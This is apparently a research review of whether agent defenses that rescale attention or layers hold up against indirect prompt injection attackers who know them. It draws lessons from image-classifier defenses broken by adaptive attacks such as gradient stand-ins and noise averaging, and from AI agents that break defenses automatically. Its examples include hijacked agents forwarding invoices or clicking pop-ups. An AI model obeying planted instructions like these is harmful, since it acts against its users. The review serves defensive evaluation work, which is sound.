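# Do agent defenses that change attention or layers survive attackers who know them?

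## What these defenses change and what it means to know the defense

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search the web, read a mailbox, run code or click on a screen, and it chooses each step itself. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a web page, an email or a tool's output so that the agent carries it out as though the user had asked. Most defenses work on the text that goes into the model or the actions that come out. A newer family changes the computation in between, for instance by strengthening some of the model's layers or reducing the model's attention to untrusted text. The developers of these defenses report very low rates of successful attack. How meaningful those rates are depends on what the attackers in the tests knew about the defenses.

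### The agent loop, and how planted text redirects it

An agent works in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides this loop into six steps. The agent receives instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason about a plan. It then generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result, as text, to everything the model has read so far. Then the agent chooses its next action.

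At step t the model works from a growing record, which *ICON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents as the user's instruction, all past actions and all past tool outputs. The attacker can write only into the tool outputs, but that is enough to hijack the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to list the meetings mentioned in this week's email. The agent calls the mail tool and gets ten messages back, including one from an outsider that tells the agent to forward an invoice to an outside address. An agent that keeps to its task treats this sentence as part of the email's content, while a hijacked agent forwards the invoice in its next tool call. The attack is harder to notice when the user does want a payment made and the planted text changes only the account number, because the tool call then looks proper.

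The weakness comes from how the model receives its input. A conventional program has separate channels for commands and data, but an agent puts the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email in one sequence of text, separated only by markers that nothing in the model enforces.

Agents that operate a screen face the same problem with images. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to two test environments for computer-using agents. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared, and their task success fell by 47%. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 newer models and 41,824 attack runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks still worked, and greater capability did not by itself make a model more robust.

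One attack on screen agents is outside the scope of what follows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested notifications sent to phone agents during the 3 to 12 seconds the model took to decide on its next tap. The tap then landed on a changed screen, which affected up to 26% of tasks on one benchmark. The model had not read the notification when it decided, so no change to its attention could have helped with that tap.

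### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, cuts its input into tokens: words, pieces of words, or patches of a screenshot. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then processes each token on its own. With X for the vectors that enter a layer, and Norm for a step that rescales them to a standard size:

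X′ = X + Attention(Norm(X))

X_next = X′ + MLP(Norm(X′))

Both blocks add to a running total, the residual stream, so a change made in one layer carries into every later one.

An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model on which researchers have tested these defenses, has 80 layers of 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. For the token it is working on, a head computes a query vector q; for every token it may look at, it computes a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, which measures how relevant that token is to this head. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. In the notation of Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in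 *Heads of Security*:

a = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d)

output = a V

Here K and V are the stacked keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of the head's vectors, and a is the list of attention weights.

Attention weights sum to one, so reducing one before the softmax divides by the total raises the others. Suppose a head scores the user's request and a planted instruction equally and ignores everything else, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If a defense cuts the planted instruction's exponentiated score tenfold before the division, the request's weight rises to 0.91 and the instruction's falls to 0.09. A cut made after the division also shrinks the instruction's contribution, but the request's weight stays at 0.5.

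The planted text's weight of 0.09 is small but not zero, and an attacker would try to raise it. Wording that increased the planted text's score by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) would make the two weights equal again. Whether any wording can do this for thousands of heads at once is hard to settle without experiments.

Attention may be a sensible place to intervene. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which particular heads shifted their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one during an attack.

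### What counts as an internal-modulation defense

An internal-modulation defense changes how attention or layers act while the model runs, without changing the prompt's text. The four most relevant examples differ in where they act. LaSM (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2025) scales up a band of layers. ICON damps abnormally concentrated attention when a detector fires. Heads of Security scales each head's attention according to the source of the text. CounterSteer (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a fixed direction from the residual stream at every token of a tool's output, without a detector.

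The alternatives leave the running computation as it is:

- Prompt wording adds text that tells the model what to trust, as in a template reprinted in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) that forbids the agent to obey anything in its tool outputs.
- Fine-tuning retrains the model's weights on examples in which the right answer ignores the injection.
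- External filters are separate programs that inspect text on its way in or out; deployed ones, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), pair a fast detector with slower checks by a language model.
- Permission systems let the model propose what it likes and restrict which tool calls the software will execute.

The distinction between these defenses and fine-tuning is less sharp than the list suggests. Heads of Security learns its scaling factors by training, and LaSM multiplies stored weights by a constant. But both leave the model's learned weights either unchanged or only rescaled, and an operator can switch either defense off.

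Defenses that change attention or layers are new. Of the 41 defense papers that the survey by Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, three used the model's internal representations, all to detect attacks. The survey listed active masking of attention heads as a direction for future research.

All of these defenses require access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an ordinary API cannot rescale its layers. The natural users are therefore laboratories that run their own private models and people who run open-weight models, which attackers can also download.

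### What an attacker may know

"The attacker knows the defense" can mean several things, and an evaluation has to say which.

| What the attacker has | What that makes possible |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of any defense | Reusing injections that worked elsewhere |
| Knowledge that some defense exists | Varying the wording and placement without a particular target |
| Knowledge of the design, perhaps not the settings | Building a local copy, and looking for cases the design does not cover |
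| Query access to the defended system | Trying many injections and keeping whatever works |
| Full weights and defense settings | Computing gradients through the defended model, and testing each candidate offline |

The rows are not strictly ordered, because an attacker may have read the paper but be unable to query the system, or may query it freely without knowing how it works inside. Query access also varies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see the model's output probabilities from attackers who see only the finished text. Even complete knowledge of the system does not give an attacker control over it. In the threat model of *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), which is typical, the attacker controls the planted text but cannot change the user's instruction, the weights or the software around the model.

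The settings of an internal-modulation defense are the layers or heads it changes, the factor it changes them by, the detector's threshold if there is a detector, and the rule that labels some tokens as untrusted. If an evaluation gives the attacker white-box access to the base model but withholds these settings, the attacker has less than full knowledge of the defense.

In image classification, the framework paper *SoK* (2024) confirmed a general belief that information about the attacked model has a disproportionate effect on how well attacks perform. For agents, the pop-up experiments measured the effect of knowing the user's task. On one benchmark, GPT-4o clicked in 62.1% of steps when the pop-up echoed the user's request and in 8.0% when the attacker had to guess the request from the screen. Leaving out the pop-up's coordinates cut the rate from 93.3% to 11.3% for an agent that saw only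 screenshots, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that details other than the request, such as position, are relatively unnecessary. A tester who withholds one such detail can make a weak system look strong, and it is not obvious beforehand which detail will have this effect.

### Why secrecy is a weak assumption

Security engineers have a standing rule to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. It is called Kerckhoffs' principle, after an author who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), applies the rule to machine learning. It calls it unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm can stay secret, even when the attacker can only query the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a compelling threat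 model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

The details of these defenses are often already public. Yan and colleagues published the layer range and scaling factor for each main model they tested and released their code. Shilov and colleagues released both code and trained models.

An operator could take a published method and choose private settings. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a secret key if there are too many possible keys to try and the owner can replace a leaked one. Layer settings do poorly on the first condition. A 28-layer model has 406 possible unbroken ranges of layers. With eight possible scaling factors for each range (the values other than 1 in LaSM's search grid, which runs from 0.9 to 1.3 in steps of 0.05), there are 3,248 combinations, including any that damage the model. An attacker with the same open-weight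 model could search that list, or look for injections that work across most of it.

A laboratory that runs such a defense on private weights is better placed, because secrecy makes attacks harder while it lasts. But *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that relying on obscurity puts the robustness of the entire system at risk once that obscurity is gone. The only way to measure in advance how much robustness would remain is to test the system as if the secret were already out.

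### Static, adaptive, and two meanings of one word

A static attack is one that the attacker fixes in advance, without regard to the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-wording defenses that held the static attacks of a standard agent benchmark to success rates as low as 1%. When they ran an automated search against each defense, the success rate rose above 95% for both.

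White-box and black-box describe an attacker's access, which is separate from whether the attack adapts to the defense. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, gradients and defense settings, while a black-box attack only sends inputs and reads outputs. A black-box search that keeps whatever gets past the defended agent is adapting to the defense, even if the attacker doesn't know why some attempts succeed. A stock gradient method that nobody has adjusted to the defense is a weak test, even with white-box access. Nasr and colleagues complain that much of the literature goes no further than this kind of test.

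According to the 2019 guide, robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. This is true of attackers, since someone with the weights can always ignore them and send queries. But surviving one particular gradient attack is not evidence that a defense will survive an attack that uses only queries. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared a gradient method with a black-box search on agent tasks, and the search did substantially better, succeeding 45.2% of the time.

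In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack against one model and uses it on another. The first model may be an open-weight stand-in for a closed product, or the defended model with its defense switched off. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker did not adapt it to the defense.

Some papers use "adaptive" for attacks that adapt to the agent's task. *ICON* is the clearest case. Its attacker cannot see the model's internals but knows roughly what the agent is doing, such as shopping or making a payment, and writes an injection to suit. The paper presents its results as robustness to adaptive attacks, but in their main comparison Wang and colleagues did not tune any of the attacks against ICON. *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping team, uses the word in a similar way, for an attack that selects tools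 that fit the user's task and refines its prompts accordingly. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses* and the work of Nasr and colleagues, the attacks adapt to the defense.

Attacks fitted to the task are harder to stop, as the pop-up figures show, so results against them are some evidence that a defense works. But they don't show what happens when the attacker responds to the defense. A reader can usually tell the two kinds of attack apart by asking whether the attacker would have written the same text without the defense. If so, the attack is static with respect to that defense, however well it fits the task. The survey's term "context-aware" suits such attacks better than "adaptive", which is best kept for attacks aimed at the defense.

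## How image-classifier defenses failed when attackers adapted

Over about a decade, researchers published hundreds of papers on protecting image classifiers from altered inputs. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Usually, the developers reported high accuracy under attack, and the accuracy collapsed when someone designed an attack for that defense. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers overlooked this history when they turned to language models.

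### Adversarial images and how attackers find them

An image classifier takes in pixel values and gives each possible label a probability. An adversarial image is a slightly altered copy of an ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. Papers usually limit the change with a bound, written ε, on how far any single color value may move. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard bound for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Some papers instead limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. Planted text has no natural counterpart to ε, which is one reason to be careful about applying numbers from images to agents.

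Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the bound. With c for the classifier's answer, an image x with true label y counts as correct only if

c(x + δ) = y for every change δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Testers can't try every δ, so they run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find a change that the first one missed. Most of the failures below occurred because developers treated accuracy against one attack as robust accuracy.

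The standard white-box attack follows the model's gradient:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss L, a number that grows as the model gives the true label a lower probability.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from where it began.
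5. Repeat from the new image.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back:

x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Researchers call a single step of this kind the fast gradient sign method and the repeated version projected gradient descent, or PGD.

A rough calculation shows how much the gradient helps an attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). Suppose the slope of the loss is 0.05 for some values and −0.05 for the others. Moving every value by 0.031 in the direction that raises the loss increases it by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8. Moving each value by the same amount, up or down at random, typically changes the loss by about 0.09, because most of the effects cancel. Without the gradient, the attack therefore loses nearly all of its power, even though the image that would fool the model still exists.

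### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model its developers had chosen. They identified three kinds of masking and developed a way to overcome each.

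**Shattered gradients** come from a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off switches, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips no switch, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The answer is a differentiable stand-in. The attacker runs the defended model forward exactly as it is, and only when computing the gradient replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly, such as a ramp in place of a switch. For JPEG compression the stand-in is simpler still. Compression returns nearly the image it received, so the attacker computes the gradient as though the step did nothing:

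∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

where g is the compression and f the classifier behind it. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the direction is good enough. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The forward run has to stay exact. When they used the smooth version in both directions, the attack became far weaker and sometimes failed altogether.

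**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly sets some of each layer's neurons to zero, so every run of the model gives a different gradient. Attackers can average the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging ten runs per step reduced this defense's accuracy to 0%. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Averaging over samples of these random patterns cut its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although its developers had called an attack over a larger set of patterns "computationally impossible".

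**Vanishing or exploding gradients** can occur when a defense runs a long computation before classifying. Defense-GAN uses many steps of gradient descent to find the closest image that a separate generator network can produce, then classifies that image instead of the original. An attacker who differentiates through all those steps gets gradients too small or too large to use. Reparameterization avoids this by having the attacker change the generator's input z instead of the pixels. Every candidate is then an image the generator can produce, so a perfect search would return it unchanged. On handwritten digits, this attack always succeeded against a hypothetical perfect search, but it failed against the real Defense-GAN because the real search is inaccurate and alters the attacker's image. An attack using a stand-in gradient then succeeded 45% of the time, so the count includes Defense-GAN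 as a partial break.

The developers' results and the re-tests compare as follows. The datasets and bounds differ between defenses, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Defense | Kind of masking | Developers' own result | Accuracy after the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% accuracy | 0% |
| Input transformations, including JPEG compression | Shattered, in some cases also stochastic | Over 60% accuracy for the strongest | 0% |
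| Detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | 0% success for their own adaptive attack | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | Tested with a one-step attack only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Under 5% attack success on the strongest model | 55% |

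These techniques still work on much newer targets. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defenses that clean up the images an agent receives, including web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defense and 8.3% against one who used a stand-in gradient. With added random noise, accuracy was 39.6% against the unaware attacker and 12.1% against one who averaged over only two random draws per step. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either comparison.

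### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

After 2018 it became normal for defense papers to include an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined how well these attacks were carried out. They broke all thirteen of the defenses they selected from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of the developers had already tested their defenses with attacks they called adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses for their teaching value, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defenses would fail. But it does show that an adaptive attack in a paper, even a peer-reviewed one, gave little assurance that the defense was robust.

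The developers had mostly tried to test their defenses against adaptive attacks, but those attacks were incomplete. An attack can leave out the component that is hardest to differentiate, so it never tests the whole defense. It can also maximize a loss that rises without bringing the image any closer to a wrong label. Extra loss terms meant to handle each part of a defense can make an attack harder to optimize than plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the plain version.

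One detector tested in the 2018 study used local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's distances to its nearest neighbors are spread, to recognize adversarial images. Its developers did not offer it as a defense, but they argued that it was hard to evade. They tried an adaptive attack that added the detector's score to the loss, and it never succeeded. The score depends on which neighbors are nearest, and that set changes as the attack alters the image, so the score's gradient pointed the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The attack that took account of the detector was much weaker than the one that ignored it, so a reader who checked only whether the detector's paper included an adaptive attack would have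 been misled.

Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if someone constructs it after the defense is completely specified. If the developers change the defense in response to a break, they need a new adaptive attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues liken the last adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

### k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that altered activations

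One of the thirteen defenses is especially similar to the agent defenses because it changed how a network's layers act rather than changing the input. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the usual activation function, the simple operation each layer applies to its outputs, with one that keeps the layer's k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. The developer sets k as a fixed fraction of the layer's size, and smaller fractions seemed to give more robustness.

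If a layer passes on only its k largest outputs, k is 2, and the outputs are 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5, the layer passes on 3.0 and 2.1. If a small change to the image raises the third output to 2.2, the layer passes on 3.0 and 2.2 instead. The 2.2 feeds into different weights in the next layer than the 2.1 did, so the small change makes the network's output jump. Xiao and colleagues proved for a single layer with random initial weights that such jumps become dense as the layer gets wider, so that almost any small move away from an image crosses one. The gradient exists between the jumps but doesn't predict the output beyond them. Training still works because the jumps are sparse when the weights change and the image stays fixed.

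Xiao and colleagues knew the 2018 results well and argued that k-Winners-Take-All differed from the broken defenses because it destroyed the gradient instead of hiding it. They also considered whether an attacker could estimate the gradient by replacing k-Winners-Take-All with a smooth approximation. They knew of no such approximation, and argued that if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the accumulated errors would make the estimated gradient useless. Their networks outperformed ordinary ones against PGD and several other white-box attacks in every setup they tested.

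This reasoning may well be right about stand-in gradients. Tramèr and colleagues did not need one. They evaluated the model at many points close to the image and estimated from the results which way the loss rose on average. The standard form of such an estimate, with n small random offsets u of variance σ², is

estimated gradient = (1 / nσ²) · Σ L(x + u) · u

The loss of a k-Winners-Take-All network is jagged at individual points, but it still has a slope over a small neighborhood, and an attacker can follow that slope without differentiating the model. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.16%, from 50.0% against the developers' attacks.

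The developers had ruled out an attack they knew about, but their theorem concerns the gradient rather than the images, so it did not show that adversarial images were rare or hard to reach. Testing with several attacks did not help much, since PGD and similar methods all depended on the same local gradient, and whatever defeats one is likely to defeat the rest. A sharp threshold or hard selection inside an agent defense could defeat these attacks in the same way, whether or not its developers intended it.

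### Signs that an attack is weak

An attack can have a low success rate because the model is robust or because the attack is poor. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a poor attack, each a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly.

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. White-box access includes black-box access, so the gradient must be misleading. A transfer attack that wins is the same kind of evidence.
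- An attack with no bound on the change fails to reach 100%. An attacker who may change the image without limit can replace it with another image, so any failure here belongs to the attack.
- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the bound does not raise the success rate.

Some of these signs were already visible in the original papers, though it took new attacks to show how serious the problem was. Thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training (training a model on attacked images), had a reported accuracy of 80% against the paper's own white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images made on a different model. In the Defense-GAN paper, an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image fooled the weakest model only 30% of the time.

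The signs work in one direction only. Athalye and colleagues warned that they may not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to use them as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that did so, and then give a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add in each place. It shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a network on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with adversarial training, and compared it with versions that also had the noise:

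| Model (bound 4/255) | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy when PGD averages over 25 noise draws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 50.94% | Not applicable (no noise) |
| With noise on the weights | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| With noise on the layer outputs | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Noise on the weights seemed to add almost ten points of accuracy under the ordinary attack, but when the attack averaged over draws of the noise, accuracy was more than six points lower than without noise. The robustness that remained presumably came from the underlying adversarial training, which is a good reason to test any added component against the same model without it. The pattern also held for a vision transformer, which is built from the same attention and MLP blocks as a language model. At the same bound, its accuracy was 27.24% without noise. With noise in its MLP blocks, its accuracy was 31.07%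 under ordinary PGD and 25.90% when the attack averaged over five draws. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the usual checks, but they say this would not catch every case.

### What held up

Two of the nine ICLR defenses did not mask gradients, and both used adversarial training. For each batch of images, the developer runs a gradient attack on the current model and then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked images correctly. With θ for the weights, training looks for

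θ* = arg min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training searches for the changes to each image that most increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to reduce that error. The best-known version still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims. A variant, cascade adversarial training, had 15% accuracy under attack at about half that limit, close to the 16% its developers had claimed.

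Adversarial training has since improved greatly, though it took years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of images attacked at essentially the same bound. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a scaling study in which robustness grew with model and dataset size but leveled off near 90%, well above any model in Bunzel's survey. It leveled off partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

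Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same architecture, where such figures existed. For ImageNet the difference was 8.5 points. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training also scales poorly with model size, and its protection does not carry over from one threat model to another. For example, a model trained against small changes to every pixel may have little protection against a different kind of change.

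Adversarial training is also only as good as the attack used in training. The developers of thermometer encoding trained their model against their own attack, which worked poorly on encoded inputs. The model kept 80% accuracy against that attack but only 30% against the one by Athalye and colleagues. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30%, so adding the encoding had weakened the model, even though the developers' tests had suggested a large improvement.

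Certified defenses take a different route and prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof covers every attacker, including one who has read it, so there is nothing for a cleverer attack to find inside the certified radius. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no change with a Euclidean size below

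R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a larger majority gives a larger radius. In practice the system estimates p by sampling, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

With σ at 0.25 and a 99% majority, the certified radius R is about 0.58. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 0.031 makes a change with a Euclidean size of 1.72, about three times that radius. Certifying against a change that large at the same noise level would require a majority so close to 100% that no practical number of samples could establish it. More noise would give a larger radius but make the images harder to classify. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes this limitation, stating that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see and that the overhead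 is substantial.

Attackers have also targeted certified defenses. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), describes the Shadow Attack, in which the attacker makes changes that are larger than the certified radius but still look natural, and gets the system to issue a certificate for the wrong label. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind the certificate, because the theorem guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

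### What standard attack suites changed

In the early years, each team chose its own attack and settings, and a poor choice made a defense look good. AutoAttack, a suite from 2020, removed that choice by running four attacks with no settings to tune. Three of the attacks use gradients, and one only sends queries. When its developers re-tested published defenses on a large scale, nearly all of the accuracy figures were lower than reported. AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, which is the source of the accuracy figures in Bunzel's survey.

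RobustBench ranks only models that have generally nonzero gradients, give the same output each time they process the same input, and don't run an optimization loop before answering. These rules exclude the usual sources of shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients, with roughly one rule for each. The maintainers make an exception for defenses with provable guarantees. The rules make the ranking more trustworthy but leave out the defenses that are hardest to evaluate.

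The gradient attacks in AutoAttack adjust to each model, but they aren't designed around its particular defense, and developers who know a fixed suite in advance can end up building a defense that resists it and little else. The RobustBench maintainers acknowledge this danger and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack itself flags a result as possibly too high. They want the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved for each model. Defenses that compute part of their protection at test time, or that combine answers from several layers, are especially hard for a fixed suite to evaluate. In practice, a suite is a good way to reject weak defenses with little effort.

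### Whether agents can do the breaking

Tramèr and colleagues mainly argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Some of their strategies worked on several defenses, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and someone had to study each defense and tune the attack to it. Their claim was reasonable in 2020, when automation meant a fixed procedure like AutoAttack. AI agents that read code and revise their own attempts have since weakened the claim.

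The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark measures how well AI agents can break image-classifier defenses. The agent receives a defense's code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that the defended model misclassifies. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that other researchers had rewritten as clean exercises for students. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real code, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. An agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but far fewer of the real implementations.

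Carlini and colleagues divided the attack process into four steps. The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, found a working one-step attack for 13, and extended it to a full attack for 11. Of the 40 defenses that survived, 29 did so without the agent ever obtaining a gradient. Old software was a large part of the trouble, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When an agent had a gradient that the defense had masked, it never correctly identified a fix. These defenses survived because of the attacker's limits, so their survival is not evidence that they are robust.

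In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses. The 2025 agents were stopped mostly by programming difficulties, and models have become much better programmers since then, so current agents could probably break at least 37% of the real defenses.

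*Claudini* (2026) went further with language models by having agents develop attacks without human involvement. The agents received a library of existing white-box attacks, earlier results, and a script that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. They then proposed, tested and improved their own attacks, which significantly outperformed more than thirty existing methods in tests that included prompt injection. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum for evaluating a defense. That seems right as a minimum, but it is less clear how much a failed search should reassure developers. The agents did significantly worse without the library, so they depended heavily on attacks that people had already invented. Breaking a defense that changes a model's computation in a new way may require an idea that the library does not contain.

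## Image defenses that changed their own computation

Some image defenses acted while the classifier was running, by altering each image, adjusting the network's activations, or taking a vote among its layers. They are the closest precedents for the agent defenses. Two re-evaluations cover ten of them in total, and none kept the robustness its developers had reported, although in the most recent case the attackers also had to correct a serious mistake of their own.

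### Nine defenses that adjusted themselves to each image

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defenses dating from 2020 to 2022 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. "Adaptive" here describes the defenses, which recompute part of themselves for every input, rather than the attacks. Each defense is built around an ordinary classifier that applies the same fixed parameters to every image.

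Seven of the nine defenses use what Croce and colleagues call input purification, in which the system changes the image before the classifier sees it, usually by running an optimization meant to undo an attack. The other two use model adaptation, which changes the classifier's parameters or activations instead of the image. All nine compute their answer iteratively, seven need an additional network, and three involve randomness. Classifying an image with these defenses took 2 to 518 times as long as with the ordinary classifier.

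One of the model-adaptation defenses, closed-loop control, is especially close to activation steering. Its developers assumed that the representation of an adversarial image becomes more corrupted with every layer it passes through. The defense therefore adds an offset uᵢ to the output hᵢ of each layer i:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + uᵢ

It computes new offsets for each image, using several steps of gradient descent, so that the corrected activations fit a compressed description of normal ones. The developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. But they had attacked only the underlying classifier and passed the resulting images to the defended one. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive the offsets to zero and because the gradient of the whole optimization was too hard to calculate.

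Croce and colleagues reject both arguments. The defended model can give a wrong answer while the offsets are far from zero, and an approximate gradient is enough for an attack. To get one, they let the defense choose its offsets, then differentiated only the final pass through the network, where the offsets are fixed numbers added to the activations. Their reproduction of the defense had 34.5% accuracy against the kind of attack the developers used. The same 20-step attack with the approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger gradient method reduced it to 5.6%.

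### Fitting the attack to each defense

No single attack worked best against all nine defenses, but nearly all of the techniques already existed. Croce and colleagues used stand-in gradients, averaging over random draws, transfer attacks and query-based attacks, and most of their work was finding the right combination.

Some of the changes to the attacks were small. One defense purifies an image in several steps, and the usual stand-in gradient is computed only from the final image. Croce and colleagues also averaged in the gradients over the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed the whole sequence toward a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 3.7%, from a claimed 51%. Another defense runs 20 optimization steps per image, so they built the attack against a 5-step version and then tested it on the full one. A third defense removes noise with a generative model, and its developers had used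 a crude approximation of that process's gradient even though the process was differentiable. Using the real gradient, averaged over 200 random draws, halved the accuracy.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the bound is 2/255.

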